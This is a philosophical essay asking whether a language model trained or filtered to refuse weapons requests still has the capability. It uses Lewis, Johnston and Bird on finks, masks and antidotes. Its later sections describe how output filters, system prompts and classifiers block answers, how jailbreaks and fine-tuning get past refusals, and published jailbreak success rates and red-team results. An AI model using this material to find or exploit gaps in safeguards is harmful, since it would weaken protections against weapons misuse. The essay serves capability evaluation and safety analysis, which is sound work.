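# Masks, finks and antidotes: does a model trained to refuse still have the capability?

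## How a thing can have a disposition without showing it

Developers train large language models first on very large bodies of writing, and then usually train them further to follow instructions and decline certain requests, such as those for help with biological or chemical weapons. The finished model typically refuses these requests, but people disagree about what the refusal shows. Some think the model cannot help, since nobody who asks receives any help. Others think it can, because it learned the relevant knowledge from the training text and the safeguard only stops it from sharing that knowledge. The difference matters because safeguards sometimes fail, and a model that has the capability could then provide the help.

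Philosophers have long argued over a similar problem, mostly using examples of glasses, wires and poisons: a thing can have a disposition without showing it in its behavior. A *disposition* is a property that a thing has in virtue of what it would do under certain conditions. A fragile glass, for example, would break if someone hit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives "power", "ability", "capability" and "tendency" as other words for roughly the same idea. These words are not quite interchangeable for AI models, since what a model can do may differ from what it tends to do, but the philosophers' problem arises for all of them.

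The condition that normally triggers a disposition is its *stimulus*, and the response that displays it is its *manifestation*. For fragility, these are roughly a blow and breaking, but the everyday word leaves unclear exactly what counts as either. For example, it does not settle whether a glass shows fragility when it splinters from being twisted, or whether a house of cards does when it collapses. Philosophers therefore often replace the everyday word with an explicit formula, such as "the disposition to break in response to a blow". The phrase "capable of helping with a weapon" also needs an explicit formula, because it does not specify which request counts as the stimulus or how good an answer has to be to count as help.

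Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, explains the *causal basis* of a disposition with the example of a breaking glass. When a hammer breaks a glass, the blow and some property of the glass jointly cause the breaking. That property, presumably something about how the molecules hold together, is the causal basis of the glass's fragility. Different fragile things can have different bases. A watch with delicate works, for example, is fragile for other reasons than a wine glass. In a language model, the basis would be whatever state of the model joins with a request to produce a useful answer.

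The second is the distinction between *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* properties. A property is intrinsic if every perfect duplicate of the thing would share it, and extrinsic if it depends on the thing's surroundings. A cup's mass is intrinsic, while its position on a shelf is extrinsic. Lewis holds that dispositions are intrinsic, at least once we fix the laws of nature. He gives the example of Willie, a weak pacifist whose very large brother is strong and willing to fight. The brother hurts anyone who bothers Willie, but the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother, because its basis lies in the brother. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, accepts that vulnerability is an exception, since two intrinsically identical things can differ in how vulnerable they are when an external device protects only one of them.

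### The simple conditional analysis

In the early twentieth century, philosophers who wanted to build the language of science out of observable facts looked for a way to define words like "soluble". Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule: if a thing goes into water, then it is soluble just in case it dissolves. The rule gives no verdict on a sugar lump that never gets wet. A better candidate was a counterfactual conditional, a statement about what *would* happen if something were the case, and Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed some version of it. Philosophers now call it the *simple conditional analysis*:

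> A thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s at t.

"If and only if" combines two claims. The first is that if the glass is fragile, it would break when struck. The second is that if it would break when struck, it is fragile. Both seem plausible, and both appear in arguments about AI models. People who conclude from a refusal that a model lacks a capability rely on the first claim, since they infer that the disposition is missing because the stimulus occurred and the manifestation did not. The second claim is used to conclude from a harmful answer that the model had the capability all along.

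Counterexamples exist in both directions.

### Martin's electro-fink

The best-known pair of examples comes from the philosopher C. B. Martin, who published it in 1994 after it had circulated by word of mouth for years. Lewis considers it decisive. Hájek disagrees in *Minkish dispositions*, but quotes the original case, in which a dead wire is connected to a machine called the electro-fink. The machine detects when a conductor touches the wire. At that moment it makes the wire live, and keeps it live until the contact ends.

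Here "live" means having the disposition to conduct current when touched by a conductor. The conditional is true of this wire, because current would flow if a conductor touched it. But the wire is dead as long as nothing touches it, because it has no causal basis for conducting. It acquires one only on contact, soon enough for current to flow. Lewis calls this a *finkish lack* of the disposition. The conditional is true but the disposition is absent, so the second half of the analysis fails.

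Martin then set the machine to a reverse cycle. Now the wire starts out live, and the machine makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire has the disposition, and its basis is in place, right up to the moment of contact. Then the basis goes, no current flows, and the conditional turns out false of a wire that was live all along. This time the first half fails. Something that removes a disposition in this way, when the stimulus arrives and before the manifestation can occur, is a *fink*. (Some writers reserve "fink" for the first setting of the machine and call the second a "reverse fink"; Lewis's usage, which is the more common one, goes the other way.)

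Lewis discusses a difficulty about timing. If the machine needs a moment to react, a little current should flow first, and the conditional would be true after all. If the machine reacts instantly, the case involves a kind of causation that we never meet, and our judgments about it may be unreliable. Lewis avoids both problems by changing two details. The machine need only be quick, and the response in question should be a current strong enough and long enough to electrocute someone. Electrocution takes time, so the machine can cut it short. With those changes, the electro-fink on its reverse cycle is simply a sensitive circuit breaker.

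Household examples are easy to find among processes that take time. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, describe a fire in a fireplace that would burn the house down if it got too hot. The owners have fitted a heat detector and a sprinkler, and the sprinkler puts the fire out before that can happen. The heat that would have led the fire to burn the house down also removes its disposition to do so.

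Lewis adds an imaginary case of his own to show why the disposition is there beforehand. A sorcerer watches over one fragile glass from a production line, ready to make it tougher the instant anything hits it. Until then he does nothing to it. The glass is a duplicate of its neighbors, which are certainly fragile, so if dispositions are intrinsic, this glass is fragile too. The argument applies less easily to the wire. In the version in *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004), the machine makes the wire dead by cutting its connection to a generator, so part of what made the wire live was outside it.

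### Johnston's angel

Two years before Martin's paper appeared, Johnston (1992) described similar cases in *How to Speak of the Colors*, which asked whether being green could simply be a disposition to look green. In one, a shy chameleon is green in the dark, but it senses when someone is about to look at it and blushes red. It is green, but it would not look green to a viewer. Johnston argued that such cases count against a crude view of dispositions rather than against the dispositional view of color, and supported this by constructing an exact parallel about fragility for each case.

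A case parallel to the chameleon's is a fragile glass cup watched over by an angel, who has decided to make it shatterproof if it begins to fall or if a hammer is about to hit it. Johnston calls this *altering*. As with a fink, the basis of the cup's fragility disappears and the cup would not break, but the angel acts before the blow lands, on a warning that it is coming. For most purposes altering is a fink that acts in advance, though it is a slightly weaker counterexample. When we ask what would happen if a hammer hit the cup now, we normally hold the past fixed and suppose only the blow. Lewis points out that the warning has not occurred in that supposition, so a defender of the analysis can reply that the cup would have broken. That reply doesn't work for the quick circuit breaker.

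*Masking* is different in kind because it leaves the basis of the disposition intact. Johnston describes a glass cup breaking in three stages: a few bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many bonds give way and it shatters. A packing company finds a support that fits inside the cup and prevents the second stage, so the cup survives when someone hits it. The conditional is false, as it was with the angel, but the glass's molecules hold together as weakly as before. The support blocks the process by which the blow would have shattered the cup. Johnston concludes that the cup is still fragile and that the packing masks its fragility.

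Most people find this case the easiest to accept, partly because it doesn't involve an angel. Another reason is that shippers pack glasses *because* they are fragile. If packing removed the fragility, it would be hard to explain what the packing was for.

In an example of *mimicking*, an angel who finds a gold chalice garish has resolved to shatter it if anyone drops it. The chalice would therefore shatter if dropped, but only because of the angel, since gold is not fragile. As with Martin's dead wire, the conditional is true and the disposition is absent. But the wire becomes live on contact, whereas the chalice never gains any basis for fragility. Handfield and Bird have a version without the supernatural, in which an iron cooking pot has a grenade and a sensitive detonator attached.

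Johnston also allows for veridical mimicking, in which a thing has the disposition but something else causes the manifestation. Suppose the cup is fragile, but a deranged guardian angel smashes it on impact for reasons of its own. An observer who infers that the cup was fragile is right, but by luck. Some mimics are hard to classify. Lewis reports a story, due more or less to Daniel Nolan, about a Hater of Styrofoam who tears up any styrofoam dish on hearing the sound it makes when struck. The dish's own properties play a part, since they produce the sound. Lewis is willing to say that such a dish is disposed to end up broken, though not by the direct process we expect of fragile things. He leaves open whether calling it fragile would be false or merely misleading.

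### Bird's poison

Lewis had tried to repair the analysis by adding, in effect, that the causal basis must stay in place long enough to produce the manifestation. Alexander Bird answered in 1998 with cases in which the basis stays but the manifestation does not occur. The leading example is a fatal poison, meaning a substance with the disposition to kill whoever swallows it. A person can swallow a fatal dose and survive because they also took an antidote. The antidote may work by changing the person's physiology without changing the poison. The poison then keeps its causal basis and its disposition, even though the conditional "if this person swallowed it, this person would die" is false.

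Schrenk's *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* recounts another of the 1998 examples. A uranium pile above critical mass has the disposition to chain-react catastrophically. As radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism inserts boron rods into the pile. The rods absorb the radiation and prevent the catastrophe, but the uranium itself does not change.

In the 2004 paper, Bird explains that a disposition normally manifests when the properties that make up its causal basis combine with certain further conditions, typically in the environment. A fink removes the causal basis, while an antidote interferes with "the conditions that are normally appropriate to the functioning of the disposition". Handfield and Bird's fireplace example shows how similar the two can be. The sprinkler is a fink. If it is replaced with steel plates that drop around the hearth when it gets too hot, the plates are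 an antidote, because the fire burns as fiercely as before but cannot spread.

The philosophical sense of "antidote" is narrower than the medical one. If a drug broke down the poison before it could act, a doctor would call the drug an antidote, but Bird would call it a fink.

Johnston's definition of a mask differs slightly from Bird's definitions of an antidote. Johnston defines a mask by its result, as something outside both the thing and the circumstances of the test that is a cause of an outcome incompatible with the manifestation. Bird's 2004 definition identifies an antidote by what it interferes with. His 1998 definition, quoted in *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, identifies it by its place in the sequence of events, as something that has the effect of "breaking the causal chain leading to r". Johnston requires a mask to be external,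 but Bird does not require this of an antidote. He discusses an irascible man who believes that anger is a sin and bites his tongue, which might count as an antidote although it all takes place within the man. Johnston's formula, read strictly, also does not require the disposition's basis to survive, so it would cover Lewis's sorcerer, who is an outside cause of a glass's staying whole. Only the example of the packed cup makes clear that a mask leaves the basis intact.

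These differences between masks and antidotes rarely affect a verdict, and most later writers ignore them. Handfield and Bird say that antidotes are "also known as masks", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the packed glass example to both Johnston and Bird. Both definitions cover the central cases, in which the basis is in place, the stimulus is present and the manifestation is blocked. "Mask" is the more convenient word because it doesn't suggest medicine. Philosophers do dispute whether a mask can be internal to the thing whose disposition it masks, but the same question arises for antidotes.

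The line between masks and finks matters more, though it too can blur. Bird's irascible man might instead swallow a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, and that would be a fink. Firefighters who soak a building both remove its disposition to burn and obstruct the spread of the flames, and Handfield and Bird see no objection to counting them as fink and antidote at once. Turyn's *On dispositional masks*, which calls finks, masks and antidotes all "interferers", explains why the distinction is still worth keeping. The best explanation of why a finked glass survived is that it had stopped being fragile, while the best explanation for a masked glass is that something interrupted the breaking. One can add that the packed cup is as breakable as ever if the packing is removed after the blow, whereas the glass toughened by the sorcerer's spell stays tough after the sorcerer leaves.

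### Attempts to save the analysis

Martin anticipated the reply that the conditional was meant to hold only when other things are equal, and Schrenk explains the problem with it. If "other things being equal" stands for a list of every possible fink, mask and other interference, the list may well be endless. If it means only that nothing stops the disposition from showing itself, the analysis becomes circular: the wire is live if current would flow provided that nothing made the wire not live.

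Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the analysis differently. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the packed glass lacks the disposition to break under a blow but has a more specific one, to break under a blow in the absence of packing. The corresponding conditional is true, so the counterexample disappears. Lewis similarly suggests defining poisons by what they do to people who have not taken the antidote. He suspects that the choice between this approach and talk of masking may only be a choice about how we describe the same facts.

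Bird thinks this kind of definition also undermines explanations that appeal to dispositions. Suppose we define a poison as whatever kills people who have taken no antidote to any poison. A man takes dimercaprol, which is an antidote to arsenic but useless against snake venom. A cobra then bites him, and he dies. The venom killed him because it was poisonous. But he had taken an antidote to *some* poison, so the stimulus in the new definition never occurred, and the disposition it defines cannot explain his death. *On Two Recent Defenses* makes a more general objection to Choi. It argues that nobody can list all the factors to exclude from the stimulus without already knowing what fragility is, so the circularity Martin identified returns when we specify the stimulus.

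Hájek's position is perhaps the most useful for thinking about AI models. He grants that the sorcerer's glass is fragile but denies that it has the disposition to break when struck, because in its actual surroundings it would not break. For Hájek, the mistake was to treat the everyday word "fragile" and the philosophers' formula as equivalent. Whether or not he is right about glass, he separates the question of what a thing is like from the easily confused question of what it would do if someone applied the stimulus here and now. Defenders and critics of the simple analysis all accept that the packed cup would survive a blow today and would break without its packing. They disagree about which of these facts the word "disposition" should describe. Similarly, two people might agree about everything a guarded model would do and still disagree about whether it "can" help with a weapon.

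Hájek also points out that a disposition can fail to show itself even when nothing interferes. A fragile glass with a 90 percent chance of breaking under a given blow may survive by luck, or the blow may land on the glass's one small strong spot. Turyn warns against calling such cases masks, since a fair coin that comes up heads has not had its disposition to come up tails masked. A real mask need not be perfect, though. Bubble wrap that cuts the chance of breaking from 100 percent to 10 percent still masks the glass's fragility, even when the glass breaks anyway. Language models usually produce their answers with some element of chance, and the wording of a request can matter a good deal, so one refusal may reflect a safeguard, chance, or a wording that happens not to bring out the capability.

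### The safeguards on a language model

Training produces a model's *weights*, the very large set of numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a computer able to run them has a copy of the model. The weights are the closest thing in a language model to the molecular structure of the glass. *Refusal training* is further training that changes the weights so that the model declines hazardous requests.

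Other safeguards leave the weights as they are. A *system prompt* is text that a developer or operating company places before the user's message, often to tell the model what it should and should not do. An *output filter* is a separate program, sometimes another AI model, that checks an answer and withholds it if it looks dangerous. Both keep hazardous text from the user, but the system prompt acts before the model produces an answer and the filter acts afterward. With several such parts, it is easy to lose track of the *bearer*, the thing said to have the capability. Similarly, Turyn argues that a glass inside bubble wrap has a masked disposition to break, whereas the object made up of the glass and the bubble wrap together does not have that disposition at all.

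Fine-tuning and jailbreaks can both get past a refusal. *Fine-tuning* is additional training of an existing model on a relatively small set of examples. It changes the model's weights and has many legitimate uses. Refusal training is often itself a form of fine-tuning, and later fine-tuning can undo it, on purpose or by accident. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards would normally prevent. It does not change the weights. If a model gives a hazardous answer after either one, the method may have removed a mask from a capability the model already had, or it may have given the model a new one.

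A mask, in Johnston's sense, is whatever blocks a disposition's manifestation while leaving the disposition and its basis in place, as the packing in a cup does. People who write about language models sometimes use "mask" for a persona, a friendly character that the model plays over some supposed truer self, but that is not the meaning here.

Set side by side, the interferers and the two cases that run in the opposite direction look like this:

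| Kind of case | Original example | Causal basis | Simple conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink (including altering) | Live wire on the reverse cycle; the angel and the glass cup | Present at first, then lost | False, though the thing has the disposition |
| Mask | Packed glass cup | Kept | False, though the thing has the disposition |
| Antidote | Poison in a treated person | Kept | False, though the thing has the disposition |
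| Finkish lack | Dead wire and electro-fink | Absent at first, then gained | True, though the thing lacks the disposition |
| Mimic | Gold chalice and angel | Absent throughout | True, though the thing lacks the disposition |

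## Output filters and system prompts: interference from outside the model

Suppose someone asks a company's chatbot for help making a nerve agent. The request goes through several pieces of software before a reply comes back. Each can stop the user from getting help, but they act at different points, and the term "mask" describes some better than others.

The company's software first puts its system prompt in front of the message. An input check may then block the text or send it to another model. If the text gets through, a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model. The model takes this list of tokens and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. An output check reads the answer, sometimes while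 the model is still writing it, and withholds it if it looks dangerous.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the core function alone, which the architecture and weights determine. They treat the tokenizer, sampling procedure, filters and system prompt as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert is inspecting vases, because evaluators routinely change these things and still take themselves to be testing the same model. But they regard this choice as largely a convention, and think it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation.

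An input check that blocks a request is more like catching a hammer before it hits a glass than like packing the glass, because the request never reaches the weights. An output check acts after the weights have produced an answer. If the manifestation is *writing* a useful answer, it has already happened, and the filter has masked nothing. If the manifestation is the user's *receiving* a useful answer, the filter has blocked it and left its basis intact, as packing does with the glass. People who worry about weapons mostly care about what reaches the user, so the second description is natural. On that description an input check can also count as a mask, provided the stimulus is the user's sending the request.

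A filter can also send a request to another model, which makes the original model's capability harder to judge. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the system tells the user. Without that notice, someone testing Fable 5's knowledge of biology could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's. Those answers, good or bad, would not be evidence about Fable 5's weights.

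Some external layers don't interfere with the model's answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds a short instruction after each reply, asking the model to assess whether the conversation involves misuse. On Fable 5, this flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The flags help human reviewers decide which conversations to look at.

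### The perfect content filter

Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that, unlike real ones, never makes mistakes. Whenever the model is about to produce a certain sort of harmful output, the filter stops it. They think the combined system of model and filter lacks the harmful ability, but the model itself keeps what they call its *generic* ability and lacks only a *deployment-specific* one.

The distinction comes from work on human abilities. "Jian can hit a home run" is a generic claim, which can be true even if "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is false. A model has a generic ability, roughly, if there are some background conditions in which it would reliably succeed if it tried. To test for a deployment-specific ability, an evaluator holds fixed whatever the developer controls and varies only what users can change, which on a chat page is usually just the wording. A perfect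 filter is one of the fixed conditions, so no wording will get the harmful answer out. Harding and Sharadin say that the filter has "masked" the generic ability, and compare it to thick, well-secured bubble wrap around a vase. A person standing in front of the vase still has the generic ability to break it, but can't do so while it is wrapped.

A model can also succeed in deployment without having the generic ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who works for an auctioneer and has memorized which of the vases he will ever see there are forgeries. He can detect forgeries in that job, but he has no generic ability to tell a real Ming vase from a fake. A model that has memorized the answers to everything its users will ask is in the same position. Neither success nor failure in deployment therefore establishes whether a model has the generic ability.

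Imagine two models, each behind a perfect filter. If the developer switched both filters off, one model would give a useful answer about how to make a nerve agent and the other would not. The models therefore differ, even though no test through the chat page can tell them apart while the filters are on. Someone who thinks that a capability is only what users can observe might deny this difference.

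### Identical weights behind two interfaces

Lewis's view that dispositions are intrinsic supports the same verdict by a different route. In *Finkish Dispositions* he uses it to show that the sorcerer's glass is as fragile as its unprotected neighbors. Applied to a filtered model, the argument has four steps:

1. Perfect duplicates, under the same laws of nature, are disposed alike.
2. Two copies of the same weights are duplicates in every respect that affects their answers.
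3. One copy, running without a filter, gives useful answers to hazardous requests, so it has the disposition to give them.
4. The copy behind the filter therefore has that disposition too.

The protective disposition belongs to the filter, just as the disposition that protects the weak pacifist Willie belongs to his brother.

Willie and the sorcerer are imaginary, but Anthropic has released a real pair of this kind. Claude Mythos 5 is "the same underlying model" as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. At the launch in June 2026, the company said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. It also reported that classifiers had kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks, in trials where nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Both statements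 can be true because the weights can carry out the tasks even though the weights and classifiers together did not.

The next pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, came out in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls them "two configurations" of one model. Yet on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8 percent for Fable 5.1 and 60.9 percent for Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 took the test with its safeguards on, and when they intervened in a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 finished it. Anthropic thinks this probably lowered the score. Some of the gap may be chance, but it doesn't reflect a difference in the weights, because both configurations use the same model.

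The argument also works for a single model at two times. When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers blocked almost every question about biology, including harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch and retrained it on them. In tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. From August, users could get Fable 5's help with things like interpreting lab results. It is much more natural to say that Fable 5 could interpret lab results all along. If a filter could remove a capability, we would have to say that the model gained this one in August because of work on a different program.

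One could resist the argument by denying its first step. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick has argued that some dispositions are extrinsic. Vulnerability is a leading example, and dangerousness may be another. If nobody can get hazardous help from a model, then in one good sense the model is not dangerous to the public. But a developer deciding how strong a filter to build needs to know what the model could do without one, and a notion of capability on which the filter removes the capability is no use for that decision.

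The second step assumes that the model is just the weights. Harding and Sharadin's remark about convention allows the model to include more than that. If everyone evaluated a model through the same filter, the filter would count as part of the model, and a copy behind a different interface would be a different model. That doesn't describe Fable and Mythos, since Anthropic tests both with and without safeguards. It might describe a product whose maker only ever tests the complete product.

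It also matters which object a claim about masking concerns, as with Turyn's glass and the bubble wrap around it. If a filter is perfect, the system as a whole lacks the capability, so it would be a mistake to say that the *system* has a masked capability, even though the model inside it has the capability.

### Whether a system prompt is a mask

System prompts are harder to classify, because they work through the weights. The model receives a single list of tokens, with the developer's instructions before the user's question. The same weights that would produce an answer to the question alone produce a refusal when given the longer text. It is unclear whether the system prompt interferes with the model's response to the question or the model is responding to a different input.

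Whether a system prompt is a mask depends on what we count as the stimulus. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a *query*, the task that someone wants done, from an *input*, the text that the model processes. One query can become many inputs. If the stimulus is the query, it has occurred, and the system prompt is a mask. It is much like an antidote in Bird's sense, since it changes the conditions in which the disposition operates. The system prompt is there before the question arrives, but Bird points out that an antidote, unlike a fink, can be in place long before the stimulus, as when someone takes the medicine before swallowing the poison.

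If the stimulus is the exact input, however, the weights never received the hazardous question on its own, and there was nothing to mask. If we hit a glass with a hammer wrapped in thick cloth, we could say that the cloth masked the glass's fragility or that the glass received a softer blow, but the glass is the same either way. Johnston's definition doesn't settle the matter either. It requires a mask to lie outside the circumstances of the test, and we can describe the test as asking the model a question or as asking it under those instructions.

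An instruction can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks, or hide one it has. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asking for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is right, but it is no evidence that the model can add. If the next question is 12 plus 9, the model again outputs 57, and this wrong answer is no evidence that it can't add.

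Calling system prompts masks creates a problem, because a vague or badly spelled question can also lower a model's chance of success. If any text that has this effect is a mask, users will constantly be masking the capabilities they are trying to use. It seems better to keep the word for text that someone other than the user adds, and to describe the rest as poor testing.

When a system prompt makes a model refuse, we can say either that the prompt interfered with a test of the model's capability or that nobody has yet run the test. The choice doesn't affect whether the capability survives. The system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and the model will answer as before once the developer deletes the prompt. On either description, the refusal gives us little reason to think that the model couldn't have answered.

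### "Getting specific"

A critic could accept everything so far and still see no need for masks. The alternative is what the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman call "the strategy of getting specific", which Choi and Gundersen apply to the packed glass. On this view, the weights have a disposition to answer hazardous requests *when unfiltered*, rather than an unqualified disposition to answer them. With a filter in place, the stimulus for that disposition has not occurred, so the model's silence is not an exception that a mask has to explain.

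This has some appeal because it gives testers a clear procedure, which is to turn the filter off. Lewis thought the dispute might be "only a difference between styles of book-keeping", and he adds that talking about masks achieves less than it seems to. Even someone who says an antidote masks a poison's disposition to kill will presumably agree that the poison has a further disposition, to kill people who haven't taken the antidote. Similarly, anyone who says a filter masks a model's capability should agree that the model is disposed to answer when unfiltered.

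Defining "unfiltered" raises a problem much like the one in Bird's example of the snakebite victim who had taken an antidote to arsenic. Suppose "unfiltered" means that there is no safety filter of any kind, and a model whose only filter covers chemistry gives a user dangerous advice about a virus. The model had a filter, so the stimulus as defined did not occur, and the specific disposition cannot explain the advice. To fix this, we would have to exclude only the filters relevant to each answer.

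Bird's second objection to such repairs is that nobody can list all the possible antidotes. He admits that this argument needs careful handling, because it uses a fact about our knowledge against a claim about what properties there are. But he thinks the impossibility of listing the antidotes is a sign that they have nothing in common except being antidotes to the same thing. A disposition defined by their absence is therefore unlikely to be a natural property of the kind that science deals with.

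This objection is weaker for a particular AI product than for poisons, because the company that runs the product installed the filters and can list them. The objection is stronger for claims about the weights in general, since the list would then have to include filters nobody has designed and system prompts nobody has written.

A shorter formula, such as "under ideal conditions", does not help. Turyn reports Manley and Wasserman's reply that a sheet of paper would break under ideal conditions for breaking when dropped, though nobody thinks paper is fragile. The ideal conditions for a model to produce a dangerous recipe might include a user who pastes in the recipe and asks the model to repeat it. Every working language model would then count as capable of helping with weapons.

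Turyn's own objection is that we ordinarily say a kitchen glass is disposed to break when dropped, without mentioning bubble wrap or the hardness of the floor, and the strategy has to treat this as an incomplete description. That might be acceptable if adding the missing details removed every exception, but an unwrapped glass sometimes survives a fall and a wrapped one sometimes breaks. A defender of the strategy can keep adding details, such as the height of the drop, but if the laws of nature involve chance, even a complete description won't determine whether the glass breaks.

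A language model's output also depends on chance, because the sampling procedure draws each token at random. The draws usually depend on a starting number called a *seed*, and someone defining the disposition could include the seed in the stimulus. On a given computer setup, that might remove the exceptions. But a disposition to answer this question, in these words, with seed 4,817, is of little interest to anyone who wants to know what the model can do. It makes sense for an evaluator to test the model without filters, but adding more and more conditions leads away from the general capability they want to measure.

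### Filters that leak

The perfect filter was a simplification, and the definition of a mask has to work without it. Turyn proposes one based on probability. Something masks a thing's disposition to respond to a stimulus, at a given time and in given circumstances, if and only if three conditions hold:

1. If the thing underwent the stimulus, and if it kept the basis of its disposition while the mask stayed in place, it would give the response *less* than it would without the mask.
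2. The mask is present at the time.
3. The mask plays a causal role in the reduction.

"Less" can mean in a smaller proportion of cases or to a smaller degree. In Turyn's example, a glass breaks in 50 percent of drops in an ordinary kitchen and in 20 percent when wrapped. The wrap is a mask, and it would still be one if the glass broke just as often but less badly, only chipping. The requirement that the thing keep its basis separates masks from finks. A glass that nobody ever drops can still be masked, because the first condition is about what *would* happen.

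This table shows how the definition applies to a filter. It gives the number of hazardous requests, out of 1,000, that end with the user getting a useful answer. The numbers are invented.

| Model and filter | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model, leaky filter | 600 | 30 |
| Capable model, perfect filter | 600 | 0 |
| Model without the capability, either filter | 0 | 0 |

The leaky filter is a mask because it reduces the success rate from 60 percent to 3 percent without changing the weights. It stops 570 of the 600 answers that would otherwise have got through, or 95 percent. It is still a mask in the 30 cases where it fails, just as bubble wrap is still a mask when the glass inside breaks. In the bottom row nothing is masked, because there is no reduction. Turyn makes the same point about a rubber ball, which doesn't break whether or not someone wraps it.

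The example also shows that a single failure is weak evidence that the filter was responsible. With the leaky filter on, 970 requests fail. The filter accounts for 570 of these, and the other 400 would have failed anyway, perhaps because the model misunderstood the request or happened to sample tokens that led to a wrong answer. If we know only that a request failed, the chance that the filter was responsible is therefore about 59 percent. Someone who sees all 1,000 requests fail can't tell the second row from the third without turning the filter off.

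Turyn also considers a mask that acts only when it is needed. A sorcerer waits beside a glass and, if it falls, sends out a shockwave that cancels the impact. Before the fall there is no shockwave, but Turyn counts the sorcerer's presence as the mask. Some safeguards mask a capability in the same way. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a detector that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The second classifier never runs in most conversations, but its availability is part of what masks the capability. The detector reads the model's internal activity as the model processes text, but it is still an outside interferer because the developer can add or remove it without changing the weights.

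Anthropic has published measurements for two generations of these classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first, which Anthropic trained on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules about what to allow and block. Anthropic reported that in automated tests 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model without classifiers, so the model's own training had stopped only 14 percent. With the classifiers on, 4.4 percent succeeded. By Turyn's definition the classifiers are a strong mask, and the 86 percent success rate without them is evidence that the model still has the capability they hide.

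A filter can also mask capabilities that nobody wants to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that the first system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. This increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. The second system did better, refusing 0.05 percent of harmless queries in a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic. It increased computation by only about 1 percent, compared with 23.7 percent for the first.

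To test the second system, Anthropic had people attack it for more than 1,700 hours in total. In 198,000 attempts they found one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of about 0.005 per thousand. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counts only attempts by people whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of the time, so that casual use doesn't make the rate look lower. The result can't be compared directly with the earlier 4.4 percent, which was the share of attacks that worked. The new rate measures how often people discover a serious weakness, and someone could use a single weakness many times. The test needed many attempts because such leaks are rare. Turyn notes that it takes more trials to find out whether something is interfering with one face of a thousand-sided die than with a coin.

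Turyn's other dimension, degree, matters here too. Anthropic found that some ways of getting past the classifiers also made the model worse at science. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level biology, chemistry and physics, fell from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent. A filter can therefore reduce the help a user gets even when it fails to block the answer. But the effect varied a good deal, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find approaches that preserve more of the model's ability.

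Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects and are stricter. Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for finding a *universal jailbreak*, meaning one that works across many requests, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible.

The weights keep their capability behind a real filter, as they do behind a perfect one, but the system of weights and filter does not lack it altogether, because it will occasionally produce the answer. Whether the system "can" help with a weapon then depends on how often it must succeed to count as able. Harding and Sharadin normally require reliable success before they attribute an ability, but they allow that the threshold depends on the ability, and that for some harmful abilities we may be concerned if there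 is any situation in which the model succeeds. One complete and correct answer about a nerve agent might be enough, though one right answer in 200,000 would not show that a model can do arithmetic.

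## Safeguards that withdraw the capability when it is called on

A filter or a system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but some other safeguards look more like finks, because a capability seems to disappear when someone tries to use it. One possible example is the routing of flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. To decide whether this is a fink in the strict sense, we need a definition of dispositions that accounts for finks, such as the one Lewis offered.

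### Lewis's reformed analysis

The simple conditional analysis asks what a thing would do if it underwent the stimulus. The analysis in *Finkish Dispositions* asks what it would do if it also kept the property that does the causal work. In full, it comes to this:

> A thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t and there is a later time t′ such that, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's giving r.

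B is the causal basis, such as the weak bonding in a glass. It has to be intrinsic, because otherwise having a dangerous brother would give Willie a disposition of his own. Lewis accepts that this requirement could produce surprises, and he would rather risk them than attribute that disposition to Willie. For example, if negative charge turned out to depend on the state of a surrounding aether, electrons would not be disposed to repel one another.

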